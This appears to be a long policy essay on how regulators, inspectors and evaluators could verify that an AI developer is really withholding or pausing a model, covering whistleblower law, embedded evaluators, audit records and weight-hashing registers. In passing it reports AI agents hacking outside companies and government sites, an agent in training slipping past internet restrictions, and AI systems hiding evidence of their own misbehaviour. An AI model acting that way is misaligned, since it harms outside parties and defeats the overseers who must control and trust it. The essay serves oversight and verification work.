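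Consumer protection law is a weaker check. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and regulators ask whether a statement was likely to affect customers' decisions. They would have a plausible case if businesses had signed year-long contracts for an existing model because the developer denied that a better one was coming. A case on behalf of people who only wanted the model kept off the market would be much harder to bring.

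### Employees who could expose a lie

These penalties matter only if somebody finds out. Employees are the most likely to reveal the work, because a normal launch involves engineers, testers, lawyers and sales staff. Suppose that 100 people know about the work and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 63%. With five people, it is about 5%. Colleagues share loyalties and employment terms, so their decisions are not independent and the 63% figure is probably too high.

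SB 53 protects some of these people, whom it calls "covered employees". A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem through it.

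SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who adds a routing entry for the withheld model, or a manager who sets its price, would not normally qualify. Other Californian employees are still covered by the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. But preparing a model for release after promising not to is not in itself illegal, so an employee who reported it might have no protection under either law. SB 53 also does not protect employees for telling a journalist. RAISE has no section on whistleblowers.

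Reputation depends on discovery in the same way. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May 2026, and Google disclosed it on 18 September after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The public knew nothing about the hacking for about four months even though it had victims outside Google, and release preparation has no victims who could notice it.

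### True statements that mislead and sincere ones that change

A company preparing a release can often avoid lying about it. "We have no current plans to release the model" may be true even while engineers are doing everything except setting a launch date. If the company promised not to release a model by name, it can rename the model. "Internal use only" can describe a model that is already running on the servers that would serve the public. The law may reduce the share of preparing companies that would issue a flatly false denial to 30%, but nearly all of them could still issue a carefully worded one. By Bayes' rule, a carefully worded denial therefore leaves the chance that the company is preparing a release close to the original 10%.

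A verifier learns more by asking a precise question than by accepting a general denial. It could ask for a statement, signed by a named executive, that since a given date nobody has connected the model or its descendants to customers' accounts, offered them to partners or set a price for them. If a company readily issues general denials but refuses to sign this statement, the refusal is useful information.

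A sincere statement can also stop being true. In June 2023, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and was not close to starting, according to Афиша Daily's *Глава OpenAI Сэм Олтман подтвердил, что разработка ChatGPT-5 стоит на паузе*. He could have meant it, and OpenAI still launched GPT-5 in August 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its downloadable model. Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek report of the announcement, described an indefinite postponement, and Altman said the company did not yet know how long it would need. OpenAI released the model 25 days later. The announcement was not dishonest, but anyone who took "indefinitely" to mean a long time would have been wrong.

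An honest denial becomes less valuable over time because the company may start preparing a release after making it. Suppose there is a 3.3% chance that a company is preparing a release just after its denial, and a 2% chance in any given week that a company that isn't preparing one will start. After ten weeks, the chance that the company is preparing a release has risen to about 21%.

### OpenAI's training pause

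On 25 September 2026, three days before it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its AI agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again.

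OpenAI also published a report on a separate incident of 20 September, in which an agent in training got around the company's internet restrictions. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the report explained that the technical gap was in the filtering of internet address lookups. It also said that OpenAI had stopped training, evaluation and any tool use by its "most capable models" until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system by attacking it again. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved.

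This fairly detailed account of why OpenAI would want to pause makes the pause more believable, and it contains admissions that a company would be unlikely to invent. But the evidence concerned the incident, and neither news report describes any proof that the training jobs had stopped. An outsider could not tell which models counted as the most capable, or identify the one whose training OpenAI had promised never to resume. A verifier could at least ask for the test results to check the end condition in the incident report, but only OpenAI could know when it was "confident".

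It is also unclear when the pause ended. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 53 days after announcing the pause, which could mean that it resumed training quickly, had already finished most of the model, or did not apply the pause to that model.

An earlier slowdown shows how much the wording matters. The Los Angeles Times wrote that OpenAI had also halted development of its models in July, after its AI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quoted a more limited description from August, in which OpenAI said it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. If the two accounts describe the same pause, readers of the Los Angeles Times would have greatly overestimated it.

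### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July 2026. The public learned of the pause when the company disclosed it around the start of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). A leading developer could therefore stop some of its most important work for weeks without the public noticing. The public would presumably have been just as slow to notice if Anthropic had announced a pause and kept training.

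On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if its safety work had not progressed enough by January. He also argued, WPXI reported, that six weeks is substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

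The announcement came with reasons and a rough timetable, which is more than OpenAI gave in September. To confirm it, a verifier would have to check that pretraining was not running in December and that Anthropic had planned to start in November. Outsiders had not seen the earlier schedule. A company whose new chips were arriving late could announce the same delay and get credit for caution. There is no sign that this happened, but the public evidence does not rule it out.

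People inside the company may be able to check the developer's assurance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that contained the announcement, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access close to an employee's. If they confirmed the old schedule and the absence of the training run, the assurance would be much stronger.

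### Whether public commitments bind a company

Critics doubt that statements like these constrain anyone. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that few people trusted the industry even after four leading American developers had endorsed a possible pause. One reason was that Anthropic was warning of catastrophe while preparing a very large share sale. Some officials and investors also suspected that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies would protect their lead. Outside evaluators did not resolve this distrust, because many employ former staff of these companies or accept free use of their models.

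Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI wanted to judge Anthropic by its actions. Common Dreams quoted his objection that the only federal bill the company had supported contained none of the sensible measures in Amodei's essay. In the same article, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warned that Amodei's proposals could lead to "safety-washing", in which companies continue to act dangerously but with a stamp of approval.

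Defenders of public commitments argue that several groups can penalise a company for breaking them. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Rivals then become more interested in the practice, he says, "almost without fail". If he is right, a company that secretly dropped such a practice would risk losing the people it had attracted. Some staff are willing to speak up. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading developers signed a July letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. But Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories wanted a way to verify that a slowdown was really happening, so they did not treat assurances as enough.

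Investors' reaction is a less useful signal. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the pretraining delay. Many things affect a share price on any given day, but investors did not punish the company for saying it would slow down. If investors reward such announcements before anyone has checked them, a dishonest company has more reason to make one.

Companies also revise their positions. In October, thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A month later, Anthropic announced that it was doing so. This change was towards caution, but it is another reason not to treat a company's stated intentions as fixed.

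Some proposals nevertheless rely entirely on public pressure for enforcement. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers stop certain work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and participation in the first version of its scheme is completely voluntary. Public pressure works less well against hidden preparation than against a public launch, because staff may be the only people able to notice a breach. Even outside testers have limited power. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that they need channels for reporting failures and rules that make companies fix them.

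The 30% figure is most plausible when a listed company makes a precise statement of present fact and many of its employees would know if it were false. For a vague statement by an unlisted company about work that five people could do, the figure is probably closer to 95%.

### Assurances passed on by governments

Government officials sometimes repeat or support a company's account. After OpenAI's disclosures in September, an SEC spokesperson said that OpenAI's agents had accessed no non-public information at the SEC, and the Department of Education said it had found no evidence of effects on its website or databases. These statements deserve some independent weight because the agencies ran the affected systems and could presumably examine their own records. Transluce, an outside AI evaluator, also alleged that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education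 website, which OpenAI had not confirmed.

An official who vouched for a withheld model would usually have no such records. The internal-use reports that California's emergency services office receives under SB 53 are summaries of the developers' own assessments. The law expressly requires the office to review reports of critical safety incidents but not these summaries, and it does not allow the office to inspect a developer's computers. New York's office will receive similar summaries. Companies can get such assessments wrong. METR, for example, judged that an Anthropic risk report had understated how much the company's AI development was speeding up. An official who relied on a summary to announce that a model was idle would be repeating the company's claim, and the public would trust it more because it came from an official.

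An official who only repeats the company's denial does not provide a second piece of evidence. In the example where lying has serious consequences, one denial reduces the chance that the developer is preparing a release from 10% to 3.3%. A second, independent source of equal quality would reduce it to about 1%, but the official's statement leaves it at 3.3%.

Governments could make the same mistake with each other. In September 2026 President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers. If one government told the other that a developer was not preparing a model for release, the assurance would have passed through two sets of officials, and possibly none of them would have looked at the developer's systems. Governments have accepted uncheckable promises before, as when the United States and Russia pledged in 1994 to stop aiming their nuclear missiles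 at each other.

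## Inspectors and auditors inside the company

An inspector who works inside the developer needs to rely less on assurances. The inspector can read the calendars, tickets and budgets that staff use to coordinate a launch, check them against each other and ask the people who wrote them to explain any inconsistencies.

### What an inspector would examine

An inspector would naturally start with the launch calendar. OpenAI's calendar presumably had an October date for GPT-6.1 Astra until late September. The inspector would want to know who cancelled that entry and whether anyone has since added a similar one under another name. A calendar with no release date proves little by itself, since a manager could keep the real date in a private document.

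It is hard to prepare a release without booking computing capacity, and each booking needs a quantity, a start date and a team. Engineers file deployment tickets before they change a live system, and these usually name who wanted the change and who approved it. The access log for the stored weights lists which account opened or copied the file, and when. The log should be almost empty if the model is supposed to be in storage. If staff are using the model, the log will be busy, and the inspector will have to look for unfamiliar accounts, such as one belonging to the team that runs the customer-facing servers.

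Draft system cards and budgets show whether staff outside engineering expect a release. A draft's version history shows whether anyone edited it after the company announced that it was withholding the model. The budget may be more revealing, because finance staff can't forecast revenue without knowing which products will be on sale. If the forecast includes a jump in sales that no announced product explains, an inspector should ask about it.

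| Record | What would suggest preparation | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Launch calendar | A date for the model, or for an unexplained new product | Marketing bookings, interviews |
| Capacity bookings | Chips reserved for public use with no model named | Suppliers' invoices, revenue forecasts |
| Access log for the weights | Copies made by the team that serves customers | Deployment tickets, the machines that received the copies |
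| Deployment tickets | A change that would let customers' accounts reach the model | The current routing table |
| Draft system card | Edits after the withholding announcement | Dates of recent safety tests |
| Budget | Revenue or advertising for an unannounced model | Sales targets, capacity bookings |

Most of these records have innocent explanations when read alone, so the inspector learns more by comparing them. Suppose the access log shows that the serving team copied the withheld checkpoint on 20 October, and the team explains that it was moving old files to cheaper storage. If that is true, there should be a ticket for the move, other old checkpoints should have moved around the same time, and the copy should be on a storage machine. If the team copied only this checkpoint, and put it on chips reserved for the new year in the capacity plan, the explanation is probably false.

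To defeat such comparisons, a company would have to falsify several teams' records and make them agree. It could not edit the copies of contracts and invoices that its chip suppliers and cloud providers hold. A small group working outside the normal systems would be harder to catch, especially if it used chips the company already owned. The logs may also be unreliable. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their record-keeping tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

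Private interviews help the inspector find records that nobody offered. The inspector should choose people from the full staff directory, interview them without a manager or company lawyer present, and ask several of them the same factual questions. "Which model are you working on, and when do you need to finish?" is better than "Is the company planning a release?", because an engineer can answer it without knowing the company's intentions. The most useful people to interview work in model serving, finance, sales and legal review. State whistleblower laws protect few of them, so the inspection agreement would have to forbid the company from punishing anyone for what they say.

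### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch.

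Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture are off limits.

METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

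These terms are much better than those METR had accepted from OpenAI a few months earlier. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary before publication, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the page. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had since become more open in negotiations.

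### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers, and Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says that what assessors receive will depend on the needs of each evaluation and may include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible.

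Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted to subvert safeguards during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Apollo will publish two reports. According to the announcements quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may interview.

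Apollo can publish information based on what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a team was preparing a withheld model for launch, Apollo would have to find a ticket or booking that confirmed it, or ask OpenAI to confirm it, before publishing the claim. A published refusal would be useful to readers only if Apollo could also say what it had asked OpenAI to confirm.

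An employee with something to report would also find it hard to speak privately to the assessors. If someone OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches them, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

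| Assessor and company | Subject | Length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | No end date announced | No customer data, privileged material or architecture |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | Pre-approved staff, rule on publishing what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, with a study of monitoring still under discussion | Not announced | One training run, agreed access |
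| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Not announced | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

### The White House Accord

Both companies had also made a more formal promise. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The two-page document calls for four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed.

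The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can therefore decide who audits it and how. The text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

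For a withheld model, the board committee could matter more than the external auditor. Directors can usually demand launch plans and budgets without negotiating for access, and the committee is supposed to hear directly from the auditors. But the accord covers whether a company's safety controls work, so a company that properly monitored a withheld model could satisfy all four layers while preparing to launch it.

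### What the evaluators would need in addition

None of these agreements tasks the evaluators with finding out whether a withheld model is being prepared for release. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest in principle because it covers the company's practices. If Anthropic said it was withholding a model for safety reasons and then prepared to launch it, METR could reasonably treat that as a finding about practices. At OpenAI, the closest equivalent is a second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027 and lasting about eight weeks, which would include information on how test results inform release decisions.

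The first addition to the agreement would be an explicit question that names the model and its descendants and lists the forbidden activities. Evaluators would then need the commercial records listed in the table above, which a risk assessment team may have no reason to see, and the right to interview product, finance and serving staff. They would also need the developer's internal names for its models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic gave METR codenames such as "Model 3" that differed from its internal names. An inspector who searched the deployment tickets for "Model 3" would have found nothing, even if Anthropic had been about to launch the model.

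Some of the existing exclusions would also need exceptions. If customer data is off limits, the evaluators may be unable to see whether customers' requests are reaching the model. The developer could solve this by giving them a daily count of requests to each model from outside accounts, without revealing what the requests contain. The exclusion for legally privileged material is harder to fix, because a company could discuss its release plans mainly with its lawyers. Evaluators could at least insist that tickets, bookings and logs never count as privileged.

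Evaluators would also have to report quickly. A four-month assessment that ends in a redacted report is too slow for a model that could launch within days. An evaluator could instead publish the same short statement every week, confirming that it had examined the agreed records and found no release preparation. If the statements stopped, readers would know that something had changed. The statements would reveal very little about the model, but the company could no longer prepare a surprise launch, and developers may dislike that condition most.

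Checking for release preparation would be easier in one respect than the existing assessments of a model's alignment, because it mostly requires access to records about the model rather than to the model itself. Inspectors could therefore work without ever being able to copy the weights, which reduces the risk of theft. That risk exists even at careful organisations. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models.

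### What access has revealed so far

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much outsiders can learn. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The study began before the embedded arrangement and overlapped with its start. According to the report, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the team saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and staffing, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

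METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, and estimated that share at around 80%, though with much uncertainty.

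The report also revealed models that the public had not known about. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and METR identified another unreleased one from 2022. An outsider with good access can therefore list a developer's unreleased models with their dates, which is the first thing a verifier needs. But METR depended on Anthropic to tell it about these models, and the published account does not show that it searched for others.

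METR also contradicted its host. It compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with other internal data and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. An evaluator's favourable findings are more credible if it has also published unfavourable ones, because readers then know that it doesn't approve everything.

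METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The terms of this project, which was separate from the embedded arrangement, let the company redact anything. METR could only describe its access, disclose that there were redactions and state whether its findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would help others go faster.

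Redactions would do less damage to a finding about release preparation than to the acceleration report. That report gave an estimate with wide error bars, and readers needed the evidence to judge it. "We found no deployment tickets for this model" is a simpler claim, so readers who trust the evaluator lose less by not seeing the underlying records. They would still need to know which records the evaluator requested and which of those the company refused to provide.

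### Too few people, chosen by the company

Many critics doubt that small teams can cover such large companies. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. An earlier investigation at OpenAI supports his view. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit got six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, described the agents' output as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

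Answering a narrow question takes fewer inspectors, because they can filter the records and sample what remains. Suppose five of 2,000 deployment tickets concern a secret launch, but their titles don't reveal it. An inspector who reads 200 at random has about a 41% chance of finding at least one, and one who reads 600 has about an 83% chance. Six people could read 600 tickets in a few days. Sampling can't detect a launch, however, if the team files no tickets for it.

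Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Krell argued that the comparison counts against the company, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Thomas Curry, head of the main US regulator of national banks, told the Senate in June 2012 that it had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase. They still failed to stop the "London Whale" trades, which cost the bank more than $6 billion, and a Senate investigation later found that the bank had left out or delayed information about the portfolio. A large team therefore doesn't make up for missing records. Unlike METR, bank examiners have legal authority under American law to examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

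According to Mother Jones, Anthropic and OpenAI select their reviewers, and in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual team members. An evaluator who wants to be invited back therefore has a reason to be lenient. Defenders can point out that METR has published critical reports, is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. It recently raised commitments of about $71 million. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported that Anthropic's criteria also bar evaluators from holding shares in the developer or receiving funding from it. However, METR does accept free use of companies' models, and it would struggle to do its work if they all stopped cooperating.

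Goodfire is a less convincing case. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and thezvi thought its assignment looked like contract work. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which counts in its favour, but its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers.

Inspectors who spend months in a company's office can also come to share its assumptions, a problem known as regulatory capture. Bank supervisors rotate examiners partly for this reason. AI companies could rotate inspectors too, although few outsiders have the necessary skills and each newcomer needs time to learn where the records are. Employees face pressure too. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, the researchers'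 colleagues now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

The main weakness of voluntary access is that a company can refuse or end it. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A company can also change a system after an evaluator has examined it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the same institute found a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that after OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, the institute could not properly test the final version.

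AVERI, an auditing institute led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" for comparing audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the levels as running from short audits of a single system to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. A company that secretly prepares a launch is deceiving its auditor, so only checks near the top of the scale would be reliable. The 2026 agreements, however, assume that the company is broadly cooperative.

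### Powers that a company cannot refuse

The European Union has the broadest legal powers. Its AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, the office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

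A provider that supplies incorrect or misleading information can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for one violation of California's SB 53.

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act applies to a withheld model. The Act regulates models that a provider places on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. A developer could argue that the AI Office has no right to ask about a model that isn't on the market. But the Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If OpenAI sells one model in Europe and withholds another built on the same base, the office might be able to ask about both, though nobody has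 tested this in court.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, a developer writes a safety report for the AI Office before placing one of the most capable models on the market. A draft of that report for a withheld model would be a strong sign of a planned European release. But the EU AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not provide for resident inspectors or surprise visits, so the office would usually see only the records the company chose to send.

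Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Annual visits are too far apart to give warning of a launch. But an auditor can read a year of logs in one visit, and a company that expects this has more reason to keep its promises in the meantime. If the audits concentrate on the company's published safety framework, an auditor would check a promise to withhold the model only if the developer had written it into that framework.

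Courts and legislatures can also compel disclosure without any special AI law. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. In such a lawsuit, the state's lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, though only on matters relevant to the case. Congress could subpoena the unredacted METR report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested, and could also subpoena a launch calendar. A company can contest demands from a court or Congress for months, longer than it would need to launch a finished model.

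## Identifying the stored model, its copies and its descendants

An inspector searching a developer's records for a withheld model must first know which files contain it. Model names are a poor guide. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) recounts that OpenAI released a second 6.1 model, GPT-6.1 Terra, after GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI published Terra's safety results in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), whose title has a different version number. A hash, the short fingerprint of a file, identifies the weights whatever the company calls them.

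### Registering a model without revealing it

On the day it withholds a model, the developer can keep the weights file and either give the file's hash to the verifier or publish it. To test a file later, the verifier computes that file's hash on a computer that both sides trust and compares it with the original hash.

Cryptographers call the deposited hash a commitment. It hides the weights and also binds the developer, who can't later pass off a harmless model as the registered one because nobody knows how to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. Publishing the hash has a small drawback, since a thief selling a stolen copy could use it to prove that the copy was genuine. Depositing the hash privately with the verifier avoids this.

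The developer's best chance to cheat is on the first day, when it could register the hash of an older checkpoint and keep the real model elsewhere. The verifier should watch the developer load the registered file and repeat some tests whose results were recorded before the announcement. GPT-6.1 Astra would be fairly easy to recognise because it did worse than its predecessor on some tests and better on others, and a substitute would have to reproduce both. The answers need not match exactly, because different chips round calculations slightly differently.

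A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, lets the verifier check part of a very large file:

1. Software cuts a one-terabyte file into about a million chunks of one megabyte and hashes each chunk.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which halves their number.
3. After 20 rounds a single hash remains, called the root. The developer registers the root.
4. The verifier picks a chunk at random. The developer supplies that chunk and the 20 neighbouring hashes on its path to the root, which take up only 640 bytes.
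5. The verifier recomputes the path. If the result equals the registered root, the chunk is unchanged and in its original place.

If the developer had replaced 1% of the chunks, 500 random checks would have a better than 99% chance of detecting the replacement. The checks would expose only 0.05% of the weights, far too little to run the model. The developer should mix a secret random number into each chunk before hashing it, because some chunks, such as long runs of zeros, are easy to guess.

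The tree is useful mainly when the verifier is allowed to see only a small part of the file, or when the developer has spread the file over many machines. It doesn't save much time, because an ordinary processor core can hash about a gigabyte a second and would finish the whole file in about 17 minutes.

A matching hash is very strong evidence that two files are the same, but a mismatch is almost no evidence that two models are different. A developer could make the withheld model's file fail to match by changing a single bit. Hashes can also change without any intent to deceive. Keverenge reported that OpenAI believed some early reviewers of GPT-6.2 had missed last-minute improvements. If those improvements changed the weights and not just the surrounding software, the reviewers' model and the launched model had the same name but different hashes.

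### A register of checkpoints

A hash identifies only one file, and a training run can leave hundreds of checkpoints. A 90-day run that saves a checkpoint every three hours would produce 720. The developer could withhold and register the last checkpoint, then later release the one before it.

A useful register would list every checkpoint the developer keeps from the training run, including the base model and any compressed versions. Each entry would give the root hash, the date, the storage locations and the hash of the parent, the checkpoint from which training continued. The parent hashes show how the checkpoints descend from one another. The register should also be append-only, so that the developer can add entries but can't alter old ones undetected. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind, built from Merkle trees, to catch fraudulent website certificates. For AI models,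 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released software in April 2025 that signs a list of the hashes of a model's files.

The verifier can check which models descend from which by repeating some of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposed that a developer save checkpoints along with the data used between them. The verifier then retrains from one checkpoint on the same data and sees whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) extended the idea. Repeating 1% of a run takes about 1% of its computing power, which is a lot for pretraining but manageable for the shorter stages that shape behaviour. The method isn't foolproof, because other researchers soon found ways to forge proofs under the original scheme.

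None of this would reveal a branch that the developer left out of the register. The verifier could look for gaps, such as a month of heavy computing that no registered checkpoint explains, or a model that appears in staff surveys but not in the register. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models through its access to the company, and a register that omitted any of them would have been false.

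The developer could also put the withheld checkpoint in sealed storage. It would copy the file to drives, lock them in a cabinet that opens only with both the developer's key and the verifier's, and attach a numbered seal that nobody can remove without breaking it. On each visit, the verifier would inspect the seal and check a few hundred chunks of the file. Encryption with shared keys can provide similar protection without the cabinet.

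Sealing the model conflicts with research, since OpenAI wanted to find out what had gone wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra and to build on its base model. OpenAI could seal the final checkpoint and keep a working copy on one named cluster to investigate, but that copy would need as much monitoring as the original. If the base model stays in use, the developer could also rebuild the sealed model by repeating the later training stages, which might take weeks.

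### How easily a copy escapes the register

A model with a trillion weights (also called parameters), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 billion bits a second can move that in about 13 minutes. Rounding each weight to four bits halves both the size and the time.

| Precision | Size of a trillion-parameter model | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 100 megabits a second |
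|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per weight | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 44 hours |
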